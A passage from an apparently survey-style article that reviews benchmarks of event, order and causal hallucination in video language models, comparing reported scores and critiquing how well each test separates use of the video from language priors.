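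It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better use of the video. The method pushes a model away from its blind answer, which should help on this benchmark because its filter selected questions on which the blind answer tends to be wrong. But a model that only avoided the ordinary event and guessed among the other three options would score 33%. InternVL3.5 scored 63.2%, so it must be using the video for many of its choices. Tong and colleagues report the remedies' effect only on surreal clips. On normal clips the blind answer is right, so the method may have lowered InternVL3.5's score of 96.7 there.

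They also ran the methods in reverse, to strengthen the prior. For visual contrastive decoding they set $\alpha = -1$, which gives

$$(1-1)\,z_{\text{video}} + 1 \cdot z_{\text{black}} = z_{\text{black}}$$

Without the real clip, the remaining comparison is the blind condition, in which the model answers from the text alone. InternVL3.5 scored 2.3 blind on the video question and 76.8 blind on the common-sense question. Its score of 28.8 on the video question with the video is low, but nearly all of it depends on having seen the clip. On the question that combines video and common sense, it scored 42.7 blind and 32.7 with the video. Usually two of that question's four options are ordinary events, so a model can rule out the impossible ones from the text and guess between the rest. A middling score on this question is therefore weak evidence that a model combines what it sees with what it knows.

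Fine-tuning is the only intervention in the table that raised both scores for both models by more than a point or two. Tong and colleagues trained on 400 questions and tested on 2,546. InternVL3.5's flexibility rose from 2.6 to 13.1 and LLaVA-Video's from 1.0 to 4.9. InternVL3.5's two scores now add up to 112.6, so it has begun to answer the two questions differently. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from familiarity with the format. The training and test sets together contain nearly all of the benchmark's 2,952 questions, so they share wording, script structure and generators. The overlap would be greater if both sets included questions about the same clip.

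Fine-tuning can also replace one bias with another. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, on plausible and implausible clips and then asked it to label new ones. Before training, it correctly labelled 98.7% of real clips and 10.0% of impossible ones. After standard fine-tuning, it correctly labelled 45.3% of real clips and 83.3% of impossible ones. Average accuracy rose 10 points, from 54% to 64%, but a test with only impossible clips would have shown a gain of 73 points. A version with an added module for tracking motion did better, correctly labelling 57.3% of real clips and 84.0% of impossible ones.

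### VideoHallu and Impossible Videos

*VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is broader than TheaterBench, which tests a single event in each clip. Five experts wrote 141 prompts meant to provoke violations of physics or common sense, and seven generators each produced one clip per prompt, 987 in total. Annotators wrote 3,233 questions about what looked wrong or unusual, 2,433 of which form the test set. Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4 marks the answers. In one clip, a watermelon explodes when shot and then becomes whole again. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL all failed to identify the reassembly as implausible.

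The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 51.4%, the highest of 20 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.8% and GPT-4o 45.5%. These averages don't measure how often a model answers from its priors instead of the video, because the benchmark also includes questions on counting, colour and position, where priors may not favour any particular answer. GPT-4o answered 45.4% of the counting questions correctly. Training on real physics clips and then on 800 VideoHallu questions raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's score from 51.0% to 54.2%.

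Li and colleagues also warn that step-by-step reasoning can make models rely more on their priors. One model described a generated clip of a falling feather and rock as a classic demonstration of Galileo's principle, an explanation that did not match the clip. The scores are mixed, as reasoning lowered Video-R1 from 50.8% to 48.3% but raised VideoChat-R1 from 44.2% to 45.3%. InternVL3.5 had a much larger drop on TheaterBench, from 28.8 to 13.1.

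*Impossible Videos* is a third benchmark, with 902 clips that break physical, biological, geographical or social laws, though some show events that are only very unlikely, such as snow in Singapore. In one task the model picks the impossible event from five options, and in another it has to name the event without options. GPT-4o scored 79.7% with options and 49.1 out of 100 without them. LLaVA-NeXT scored 86.4% and 34.4, and people scored 94.0% and 82.7. The scores without options are averages of a judge model's ratings and need some caution, since GPT-4o's overall score is lower than its score in any of the four categories. Events that take several frames to recognise were harder. With options, GPT-4o scored 90.6% on clips where the scene alone shows that the event is impossible and 75.6% on clips where the model must follow a change over time.

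When Motamed and colleagues gave GPT-4o the physics questions without the video, it answered 51.2% correctly, where chance is 20%. The questions ask for an impossible event, so a model can rule out the one plausible option. That raises chance only to 25%, so the wording of the remaining options must also help. Such a question is no longer a prior-violating item, because its text already points towards something impossible.

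*FADE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such hints matter for a newer model, GPT-5.6. It used 600 pairs of clips from *Taming Hallucinations* (2025). Each pair has a real clip, a counterfactual clip and a shared question whose answer differs between the two. A pair counts as correct only if the model is right about both clips. GPT-5.6 scored 84.0% when given the question and the answer options, 40.4% with the question alone and 25.8% with only a general request to describe the video.

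Open answers are harder in general, but that cannot fully explain the lower scores. GPT-4o-mini, whose results are reported separately, stayed between 91% and 94% on the real clips in all three formats, while its score on the counterfactual clips fell from 57.4% to 26.7% and then 17.7%. Some of these failures will be omissions, as with EventHallusion's descriptions. GPT-5.6 dates from before the last few months of 2026, and most of the other models tested are older, so the newest flagship models may well do better.

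### Could the models be reacting to artefacts?

Generated clips often contain artefacts such as flicker, warped shapes and objects that jump between frames. These could lower a model's score by obscuring the event, or raise it by revealing that something is wrong with the clip.

Tong and colleagues answer the first worry by pointing out that people scored 100% on their questions, but they had removed every item that people got wrong (222 of 1,206). This makes the score weaker evidence, though it still shows that the remaining clips are clear enough for a person. Their automatic inspector describes frames one at a time, so it could easily miss flicker between them. Models do well on the normal clips despite any artefacts, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the prior would give the right answer even if the picture were useless. Bai and colleagues also found that impossible prompts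 often lead to worse images, so artefacts may be concentrated in the surreal clips.

Edited real footage is a better control. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of an expected and an unexpected event, some made with a generator and others by reordering frames or erasing objects in real clips. Two open models, VideoLLaMA3 and InternVL2.5, judged more than 97% of the expected events correctly and fewer than 15% of the unexpected ones. In 17 of the 168 test pairs, the unexpected clip breaks the continuity of a movement, for instance through shuffled frames. Neither model got both clips right in any of these pairs. Shuffling adds no generator artefacts, and EventHallusion's clips are ordinary footage, so models clearly fail even without such artefacts. Artefacts could still account for some of the errors on TheaterBench.

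Conversely, artefacts may reveal the answer, especially when the question is whether a clip is real or plausible. Poppi and colleagues concede a similar risk for their generated pairs, which differ in an ordinary action. However, current models are poor at spotting generated video when asked directly. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 51.8% on yes/no questions, where chance is 50%. *Artifact-Bench* (2026) reports results near or below chance for many models on its harder tasks. Bai and colleagues got a higher figure, 76.2% for Qwen2-VL, but their generated clips showed impossible events, which may have revealed that the clips were generated.

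A model might still respond to artefacts that it cannot identify when asked, especially if every impossible clip in its training set is generated and every ordinary one is real. LLaVA-NeXT does not seem to have learned a reliable way to use artefacts as a shortcut from Motamed and colleagues' data. After standard fine-tuning, it labelled more than half of the real clips implausible, whereas a model relying on such a shortcut would have labelled most of them plausible.

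## Tests of the order of actions

The tests on rare and impossible events cover only what happened in a clip, so they cannot catch order hallucinations. An order test gives the model the actions and checks whether it can identify their order.

### Building an order question

The tester needs a clip with several distinct actions, each with a recorded start and end time. The actions must not overlap. For three actions $i$, $j$ and $k$, with start times $s$ and end times $e$, this means

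$$e_i < s_j \quad\text{and}\quad e_j < s_k$$

Suppose a woman waters a plant, then ties back her hair, then closes a window. The tester lists these actions in a random order, since a model may simply repeat the order of the list. The question can then take three forms:

- **Yes/no.** "Does she water the plant, then tie back her hair, then close the window?" Half of the questions state the true order and half a false one.
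- **Multiple choice.** The model picks from four of the six possible orders.
- **Full ordering.** The model writes out the order itself.

A model that can identify only which action comes first can do much better than random guessing. The table applies when the tester draws the false orders at random from the other five.

| Format | Random guessing | Knowing only the first action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 90% |
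| Multiple choice, four options | 25% | 70% |
| Full ordering | 17% | 50% |

In full ordering, two possible orders start with the plant, so a model that identifies only the first action is right half the time. In multiple choice, the other order that starts with the plant is among the options 60% of the time. The model then picks at random between two options, and the rest of the time it is always right, so its expected accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$. In the yes/no format, the model answers yes to any order that starts with the plant, which is correct for all of the true orders and wrong for only a fifth of the false ones.

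A model that recognises only the first action in a clip can therefore score 70% on the multiple-choice questions. If the answer options always included the other order that starts with the same action, that model would score 50%.

### VideoHallucer's temporal questions

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes 400 yes/no questions about time, based on 165 ActivityNet clips that last 34 seconds on average. The questions form 200 pairs. As in the rest of the benchmark, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25%.

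In only 75 of these 200 pairs does the model have to judge which of two events came first. In another 50, it has to judge whether an event happened at the beginning or the end, and in the other 75, which of two events lasted longer. A model could answer the questions about duration, which make up more than a third of the score, from shuffled frames by comparing how many frames show each event.

Wang and colleagues found large gaps between models and people in all five parts of the benchmark, including this one.

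### VidHalluc's sequence task

*VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) joins pairs of short clips into longer ones. Its sequence task has 600 of these joined clips, averaging 41 seconds, with one question each.

The short clips come from three captioned datasets: ActivityNet, the cooking collection YouCook2 and VALOR32K. Li and colleagues looked for pairs of clips that CLIP or SigLIP, encoders trained to match images with text, represent as nearly the same, but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, represents as different. Many video models use CLIP or SigLIP, so they should easily confuse the actions in these pairs. For the sequence task, the two clips also had to follow each other in the original video. According to the supplement to *VidHalluc* (2025), the ActivityNet and YouCook2 pairs are segments of one video, while the VALOR32K pairs are random combinations, so the sequence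 clips probably come from ActivityNet and YouCook2.

A typical question asks for the order of "cleaning the sinks" and "placing a bottle with blue liquid". The prompt also tells the model to return a single action if it detects only one. People checked the automatically generated questions and corrected 68 of the 600.

In the 2024 results, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.8% and GPT-4o 82.0%, compared with 90.2% for people. VILA1.5 scored 63.3%, and the other seven open models scored between 16.5% and 49.5%.

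A model that always named both actions and guessed their order would score about 50%, so most of the open models did worse than guessing. The instruction about single actions largely explains this. In nearly half of the wrong answers, the model reported only one action, which means it missed an event rather than hallucinated an order. The ten models averaged 44%. If half of their wrong answers named one action, about 60% of their remaining answers gave the right order. This rough estimate suggests that when many of the models reported both actions, they ordered them only a little better than chance.

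### MESH's ordering task

In *MESH*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used longer sequences from the annotated television clips of TVQA+. They kept clips with at least three actions in strict succession and removed actions revealed only in the subtitles. They describe the resulting dataset as small but do not give its size.

Each question lists three events and offers four orders. In the published example, a man in a blue T-shirt holds up a fork, a woman in a yellow dress puts her hand in her purse, and a woman in a yellow dress knocks on a door. The models received 64 frames per clip:

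| Model | Correct orders |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 51.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 39.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 38.9% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 29.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 19.8% |

Chance is 25%, so the two smallest models show little or no ability to do the task. Even LLaVA-Video is well below the roughly 70% that a model could get by recognising only the first event. However, some of these errors may come from confusing the people in a scene rather than from failing to follow the sequence. The questions identify people by their clothes, and in other parts of MESH, models often attribute one person's action to another.

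### Newer scores disagree

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *SEASON*, ran newer open models on both VidHalluc and VideoHallucer, with 8 frames per clip:

| Model | VidHalluc, sequence task | VideoHallucer, temporal part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.0% | 46.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 38.0% | 61.5% |

The two tests rank the three models in opposite orders, so they apparently do not measure a single skill. Their different formats are a likely reason. On VidHalluc, a model loses the point if it reports only one action. VideoHallucer's questions name the events, so a model never has to list them, but a tendency to answer "yes" can greatly lower its score. A larger, 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision scored 67.3% on VidHalluc, far below GPT-4o's 2024 score. All of these models are fairly small or older. Gemini 1.5 Pro was within 7 points of human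 performance on VidHalluc, so the task may not be hard enough to separate the strongest models of 2026.

Wu and colleagues' own remedy gives further evidence about what VidHalluc measures. Like temporal contrastive decoding, it subtracts the answer that the model gives to a degraded version of the clip. They compared several degraded versions. One shuffles the frames, one adds random noise, and their preferred one blends each frame's features with the average over all frames, which blurs differences in time but keeps each frame's layout. In each cell the VidHalluc score comes first and the VideoHallucer score second:

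| Subtracted version | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 / 52.5 | 59.0 / 46.5 |
| Shuffled frames | 52.3 / 54.5 | 68.5 / 50.0 |
| Added noise | 75.7 / 52.0 | 77.0 / 42.0 |
| Blended frames | 77.7 / 55.5 | 79.3 / 47.0 |

The shuffled version changes only the order of the frames. If the gains on VidHalluc came from better use of order, subtracting this version should help a great deal. It did not change LLaVA-OneVision's score, while using noise instead added 23 points. Wu and colleagues point out that noise also disturbs information about time, but it lowered both models' scores on VideoHallucer. Much of the improvement on VidHalluc may therefore have another cause, such as models naming both actions more often. Counting the single-action answers before and after would show whether they do. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the smaller gains on VideoHallucer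 to the tendency to answer "yes".

They also tested LLaVA-Video after two kinds of preference tuning, TPO and RRPO. TPO raised its VidHalluc score from 38.0% to 42.5% but lowered its VideoHallucer score from 61.5% to 59.5%. RRPO left the VidHalluc score almost unchanged at 37.7% and lowered the VideoHallucer score to 58.0%. The VideoHallucer drops are only four and seven pairs out of 200, so they could easily be noise, but neither method shows a general improvement. ArrowRL, which uses reinforcement learning on forward and reversed clips, raised Qwen2.5-VL's VideoHallucer score by 8.5 points and lowered its VidHalluc score by about one point.

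### How much of a score depends on order

A correct answer to an order question doesn't prove the model used the order of the frames. In July 2026, Rahman tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TempCompass and TVBench, by removing information from the clips step by step. TempCompass has 1,580 questions on 410 clips, covering actions, changes in attributes such as colour, direction of movement, order of events and speed.

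Each model answered the questions in four conditions:

- **Blank frames**, which leave only the question, the options and the timestamps.
- **One frame**, the first of the clip, repeated.
- **Shuffled frames**, which show everything in the clip but in a random order.
- **The full clip**, with the frames in their proper order.

These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in per cent:

| Question type | Blank | First frame | Shuffled | Full clip |
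|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute change | 33.0 | 28.5 | 42.8 | 83.0 |
| Order | 40.7 | 55.6 | 49.0 | 80.8 |
| Direction | 31.9 | 31.3 | 40.0 | 52.8 |
| Speed | 38.8 | 47.9 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| Action | 57.4 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 97.6 |
| All questions | 40.6 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 74.3 |

Two differences summarise such a table. The multi-frame gain is accuracy on the full clip minus accuracy on one frame. The order gain is accuracy on the full clip minus accuracy on the shuffled one. Here they are in percentage points, averaged over three Molmo2 models and two Qwen3-VL models:

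| Question type | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL | Order gain, Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute change | 46 / 52 | 37 / 37 |
| Order | 29 / 21 | 33 / 30 |
| Direction | 17 / 19 | 14 / 12 |
| Speed | 11 / 11 | 5 / 1 |
| Action | 9 / 5 | 1 / 1 |

The action questions hardly test time. Models answer about half of them correctly with blank frames, where chance is 29%, and Qwen3-VL-8B reaches 92% with a single frame. Speed questions need several frames, but shuffling the frames makes little difference. Only the questions on attribute change and order depend heavily on the order of the frames. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score of 74.3% does not show this, since it would still score 57.9% with the frames in random order.

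Qwen3-VL-8B's action scores drop by less than two points on shuffled video, so the model still recognises what the frames show. This is evidence against the possible objection that shuffled video is so unnatural that it confuses a model in other ways.

A different weakness of the order questions is that the first frame often shows which event comes first. Because of this, Qwen3-VL-8B scores higher on the first frame alone (55.6%) than on all the frames shuffled (49.0%). The multi-frame gain therefore understates how much these questions depend on time, so the order gain is the better measure.

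Moving timestamps along with the shuffled frames can also reduce the order gain. Rahman left the timestamps in their normal places when shuffling the frames. When each timestamp moved with its frame, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on order questions rose from 49.0% to 59.9%, presumably because the model could partly reconstruct the sequence from the timestamps.

TVBench is meant to prevent shortcuts, and the audit suggests that it largely does. Molmo2-4B averages 35.5% on one frame, close to the chance level of 31.5%. It scores 38.5% on shuffled frames and 66.2% on the full clip, so shuffling removes about four-fifths of its advantage over chance. One of the nine tasks tests the order of two actions that both occur in the clip. On this task, where chance is 50%, shuffling the frames lowers Molmo2-4B's score from 82.6% to 51.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 81.4% to 61.1%. Qwen3-VL-8B's remaining advantage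 over chance may come from a prior about which action usually happens first.

The number of frames also matters. Rahman selected the questions on TVBench's temporal tasks that Molmo2-4B answered correctly from the full clip but not from the first frame. The model answered 18% of them correctly from one middle frame, 41% from two frames, 60% from four and 80% from eight. Tests limited to eight frames, like Wu and colleagues', will therefore count some missed events as ordering failures.

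A model can use the sequence of actions and still have a low order gain. Suppose a clip shows a man unlocking a door and then opening it. A model may get the order right on the intact clip by watching it, and on the shuffled clip by relying on its prior that people unlock doors before opening them. The item then adds nothing to the order gain. If the correct order were the unexpected one, the same model would fail on the shuffled clip and the item would count in full. Order gain therefore depends partly on the share of prior-violating items, which makes benchmarks with different shares hard to compare.

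### What a good order item needs

At least two orders of the listed actions have to be plausible. Watering a plant and tying back one's hair meets this condition, but unlocking and opening a door does not, because the door has to be unlocked first. The wrong options should also use actions that occur in the clip, as in TVBench's sequence task, so that a model cannot rule them out by detecting that an action is missing.

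A model should not be able to work out the order of the actions from the first frame alone. VidHalluc's joined clips probably allow this, because they begin with the segment that shows the first action, and with only two actions, recognising the first is enough to know the order. A clip that starts a little earlier, with the plant and the open window both in view, avoids the problem. The last frame can also reveal the order, because a closed window suggests that closing it came last. Testers can check both frames by giving a model each one alone and keeping the items on which it scores near chance.

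Finally, a model should not be able to answer from knowledge of common routines. Cooking videos such as those in YouCook2 are risky because recipes have a customary order. To check whether a model already prefers one sequence, the tester can ask each question in the blind condition with the list in several orders. Items with a preferred sequence can still be useful if the tester marks each as prior-consistent or prior-violating.

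## Tests of causal sequences and missing steps

Recipes are an extreme case of events with a preferred order. A cook cuts the vegetables, cooks them and serves them, so a question about the order of those steps hardly needs a video. To find out whether a model uses the video, a tester has to show one that departs from the usual sequence, so that relying on that sequence gives the wrong answer.

REVEAL, a 2026 set of stress tests by T V and colleagues, rearranges recipe steps, replaces the whole video, removes a step, and disrupts the timeline with splices and shuffled frames.

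### Recipes in a new order

T V and colleagues take recipe videos from YouCook2, in which annotators marked where each step starts and ends, and rearrange the steps so that, for example, the cook cuts, serves and then cooks. The model has to name the first action, name the last one or give the whole sequence. In this example, a model that assumes the usual order would get the last action and the sequence wrong but the first action right.

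The same questions are then asked about black frames and about unrelated clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person footage. For these inputs, the correct response is that the video is blank or does not show the action.

To find out how many errors follow the usual procedure, T V and colleagues compute what they call the Cumulative Language Prior, which is a prior-answer share of errors:

$$\text{CLP} = \frac{N_{\text{usual}}}{N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

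Here $N_{\text{wrong}}$ is the number of questions the model got wrong, and $N_{\text{usual}}$ is the number of those on which it gave the usual answer, the one that would be right for the unaltered video. A model that gets 80 questions wrong and gives the usual answer to 56 of them has a share of 70%.

| | Reordered steps | Blank video | Unrelated video | Prior-answer share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
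| People | 94.9 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 9.3 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5 | 56.8 | 27.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.4 | 15.6 | 23.0 | 64.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 17.2 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 62.9 |

Between 56% and 70% of each model's errors are the usual answer, against 2.6% for people.

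The share does not measure how many errors a model makes. If the three conditions are weighted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano both wrongly give the usual answer to about 35% of all questions, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro has the higher share. Qwen2.5-VL-72B does so on about 58%.

Results on blank video also poorly predict how well a model does on real footage. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets most reordered recipes right but rarely reports that a video is blank, and its accuracy on blank video falls from 9.3% with ten seconds of black frames to 1.0% with 45 seconds. GPT-5-nano reports blank videos as blank more than half the time but does poorly on both kinds of real footage.

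A model may score low on reordered recipes partly because it cannot recognise the cooking steps, so its score on the intact recipes matters too. *What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares three older closed models' scores on intact and reordered videos. In one video, someone arranges stones and pine needles, lights the needles and is left with ashes. GPT-4o gave the correct order for the intact video, but gave the same order after the first and last events were swapped.

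On one of two collections of instructional videos, GPT-4o got the exact order right for 40.8% of intact videos and 2.1% of shuffled ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 37.6% to 1.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 32.6% to 2.6%. Ahn and colleagues then looked at the videos that a model had ordered correctly when intact but wrongly when shuffled. Across both collections, the models gave the same order both times for 78% to 93% of these videos.

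These models can follow a sequence when no routine conflicts with it. When Ahn and colleagues joined clips of unrelated events, such as swimming and eating spaghetti, GPT-4o gave the exact order of four events 80.0% of the time, compared with 85.0% for people. Unrelated actions are easier to tell apart than cooking steps, so the 80.0% is not directly comparable with the 40.8%. But the joined clips have abrupt transitions too, so transitions alone probably do not explain the drop on shuffled recipes.

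### A missing step

In another test, T V and colleagues remove a meaningful action from a clip and present the rest as complete. The model either picks the correct sequence from four options or writes a summary. GPT-4o-mini grades the summaries and fails any that include something the remaining footage does not show.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% on multiple-choice questions and 38% on summaries, while people scored 82% and 78%. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5-nano scored 64%, Qwen3-VL-235B 46% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 32%, against a chance level of 25%. T V and colleagues argue that recognising the right sequence is much easier than leaving an expected step out of a written summary. That is plausible, but the judge penalises anything invented, even if it is unrelated to the missing step. Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore have filled in the missing step in fewer than 62% of its summaries.

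Filling in a step can also be a reasonable inference. If a clip jumps from a whole onion to fried onion rings, somebody must have sliced the onion. A model that reports the slicing may be right that it happened, but the report is still an event hallucination because the clip does not show it. Cutting off the ending avoids this ambiguity, since no later footage implies the missing part. Chen and colleagues test for invented outcomes this way. They cut diving clips at several stages to examine how the visible part of a dive affects whether the model reports the rest.

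A gap can also leave the order of two visible actions unclear. *EvOrderBench* (2026) tests this with 579 sets of inputs from real videos. Within each set the question stays the same, but one selection of four frames shows which action came first and another does not. When the frames established the order, the best open models were nearly as accurate as three closed ones. When the frames did not, the open models correctly declined to give an order on at most 83% of inputs, compared with at least 90% for each closed model. Most open models declined mainly when the frames showed neither action, and usually gave an order when the frames showed one or both. A multiple-choice test without a "cannot tell" option would not reveal this difference.

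### Spliced and shuffled footage

T V and colleagues also alter clips from Charades and check whether models notice. Some changes are spatial, such as an inserted object, shifted colours or added noise. Temporal changes shuffle frames, mix scenes or cut several seconds. GPT-4o-mini compares the model's answers with a record of the change, and partly identifying the change counts as correct.

| | Spatial changes | Temporal changes |
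|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3 | 2.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro detects spatial changes about as well as people but misses most temporal ones. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, larger models are much better at detecting spatial changes but no better at detecting temporal ones.

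T V and colleagues attribute the temporal failures to learned expectations, based partly on measurements inside one model, but the scores alone allow other explanations. An inserted object is visible in a single frame, whereas detecting a splice requires comparing frames. Cuts are also normal in edited video, so a model may detect one without reporting it. Describing shuffled frames as one smooth action is an order hallucination, but failing to report a cut is not. Separate scores for shuffles and cuts would show how much of the problem is order hallucination.

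### Base and instruction-tuned checkpoints

T V and colleagues tested both a base checkpoint and an instruction-tuned checkpoint of Qwen2-VL at two model sizes. The base checkpoint here is the model before instruction tuning, whereas in studies of preference tuning the base model has usually already been instruction-tuned.

One test in this comparison measures deference to the user. The prompt claims that the user has carefully studied the video and then makes a false statement about it, for instance giving two actions in the wrong order. The model has to agree or disagree. Higher scores are better in every row:

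| Test | 7B, base | 7B, tuned | 2B, base | 2B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a false claim | 37.8 | 29.1 | 32.4 | 25.7 |
| Rejects a false claim about order | 38.6 | 30.1 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| Anomalies, average of spatial and temporal | 9.6 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Temporal anomalies | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Missing step, multiple choice | 27.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 24.5 |

The tuned checkpoints accept false claims seven to nine percentage points more often than the base checkpoints, but do no worse on anomalies overall. T V and colleagues conclude that the harm from instruction tuning seems specific to claims made by the user. The anomaly scores only weakly support that conclusion, because the base checkpoints already miss nearly every temporal change, so tuning could hardly lower their scores.

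The claims are also all false, so "disagree" is always correct. T V and colleagues acknowledge that without matching true claims, they cannot separate deference to the user from a general tendency to agree. Such a tendency could also explain why both base checkpoints score below the 50% expected from guessing.

None of this is yet evidence about preference tuning. Instruction tuning usually includes training on example answers without rejected answers for comparison. The comparison between the two checkpoints covers everything that changed between them, so it cannot show which stage caused the effect. Isolating the effect of preference tuning would require two checkpoints that differ only in that stage.

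### A foreign clip in a story

An expected sequence can also come from the video itself. *NOAH* tests this with 1,000 ActivityNet videos that each contain at least four events. It inserts a clip from another video at the start, middle or end, choosing clips with high, medium or low similarity to the original. This gives nine versions of each video, or 9,000 in total, averaging 199 seconds.

Models describe each video and answer pairs of yes/no questions. Some pairs ask where the inserted event falls in the sequence. Others ask about a real event and about an invented one that would fit the story. The table shows the percentage of descriptions with at least one hallucinated event, the percentage of inserted events that the descriptions leave out, and the percentage of question pairs answered correctly, where guessing earns 25%:

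| Model | Descriptions with a hallucinated event | Inserted events left out | Order pairs | Invented-event pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2 | 19.1 | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 40.1 | 14.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.5 | 34.4 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 | 35.1 | 60.0 | 53.6 |
| Video-LLaVA | 76.6 | 85.9 | 3.9 | 27.6 |

GPT-4o's score on the order pairs is below chance, so it probably often gives the same answer to both questions in a pair.

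*NOAH* attributes the errors to a preference for coherent stories, but models also hallucinate on unaltered videos. A controlled comparison suggests that the insertion accounts for only a small part of the hallucinations. Three open models described eight frames from the original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. The share of hallucinated events in their descriptions rose from 48.3% to 52.3% for Video-LLaVA, from 46.3% to 47.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 24.9% to 26.6% for LLaVA-OneVision.

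Omissions increased more. LLaVA-NeXT-Video left out 68.4% of the inserted events when it was given the clip alone and 83.0% when the clip was part of the longer video. But it received eight frames of the clip in the first case and only one in the second, so it may have had too little visual information to identify the events. Testing the model on that one frame alone would show whether this explains the increase.

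The effect of similarity also fits the coherence account poorly. If models leave out whatever disrupts the story, they should ignore dissimilar clips most, but LLaVA-OneVision made more errors when the inserted clip resembled the original. Confusion between similar events explains this result at least as well. *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that models mix inserted distractions with other events, and that this mixing causes more hallucinations than a tendency to answer "yes" does.

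### Right details, wrong event

*ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of mix-up directly. It uses 200 YouTube videos, averaging about 11 minutes, each with several separate events on one topic, such as the items in a news broadcast. For each true caption, GPT-4o writes one false caption with a detail from another event in the same video and one with a detail that appears nowhere in the video.

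In an example from the supplement to *ELV-Halluc* (2026), a news anchor reports on measles in front of a picture of a vaccine box. One false caption replaces the box with American and Ukrainian flags from elsewhere in the broadcast, and the other with a COVID-19 test. The model has to say whether each caption is totally correct. It gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true caption and rejects the false one.

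If a model recognises details but attaches them to the wrong events, the borrowed details should fool it more often. Let $A_{\text{in}}$ be its accuracy on pairs with a borrowed detail and $A_{\text{out}}$ its accuracy on pairs with a foreign one. Lu and colleagues define

$$\text{SAH ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{out}} - A_{\text{in}}}{1 - A_{\text{in}}}$$

where SAH stands for semantic aggregation hallucination, their name for this error. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 14.4% on borrowed details and 22.0% on foreign ones. The difference of 7.6 points, divided by an error rate of 85.6%, gives a ratio of about 9%. By this estimate, roughly one in eleven of its errors on borrowed details comes from attaching a detail to the wrong event. For changes to the action alone, its accuracy was 13.0% and 20.7%.

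A low ratio can be misleading, because a model that answers "yes" to every caption scores zero on both accuracies and on the ratio. GPT-4o has a ratio of only 1.0%, but its average accuracy is 8.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's ratio is 0.2% because two opposite differences nearly cancelled out. It accepted false captions with borrowed visual details 8 points more often than those with foreign ones, but for general statements about a situation, it accepted the foreign ones 8 points more often. The two kinds of false caption evidently differ in more than where the detail comes from.

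The captions also state a time range, such as 01:57 to 06:51. A model that cannot locate that segment may accept a borrowed detail because the detail does appear elsewhere in the video. Results in the supplement support this reading. Across three model families, models that were better at locating moments in a video tended to have lower ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The ratio tended to rise with the number of events but showed no consistent relation to video length.

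Lu and colleagues also used their false captions for preference tuning. The later video agent in *EVA* (2026) has a ratio of 5%, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Cause and effect

A model can report events in the right order without identifying their causes. *VERHallu* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on causes with clips from the British comedy *Mr. Bean*, where people do odd things for reasons the footage explains. In one scene, someone takes the flowers out of a vase to put meat in it.

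One task is to decide whether the first of two named events caused the second, the second caused the first, or neither caused the other. People answered correctly 86.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.0% and GPT-4o 24.5% on samples of 200 questions, while most open models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 9% and 15%.

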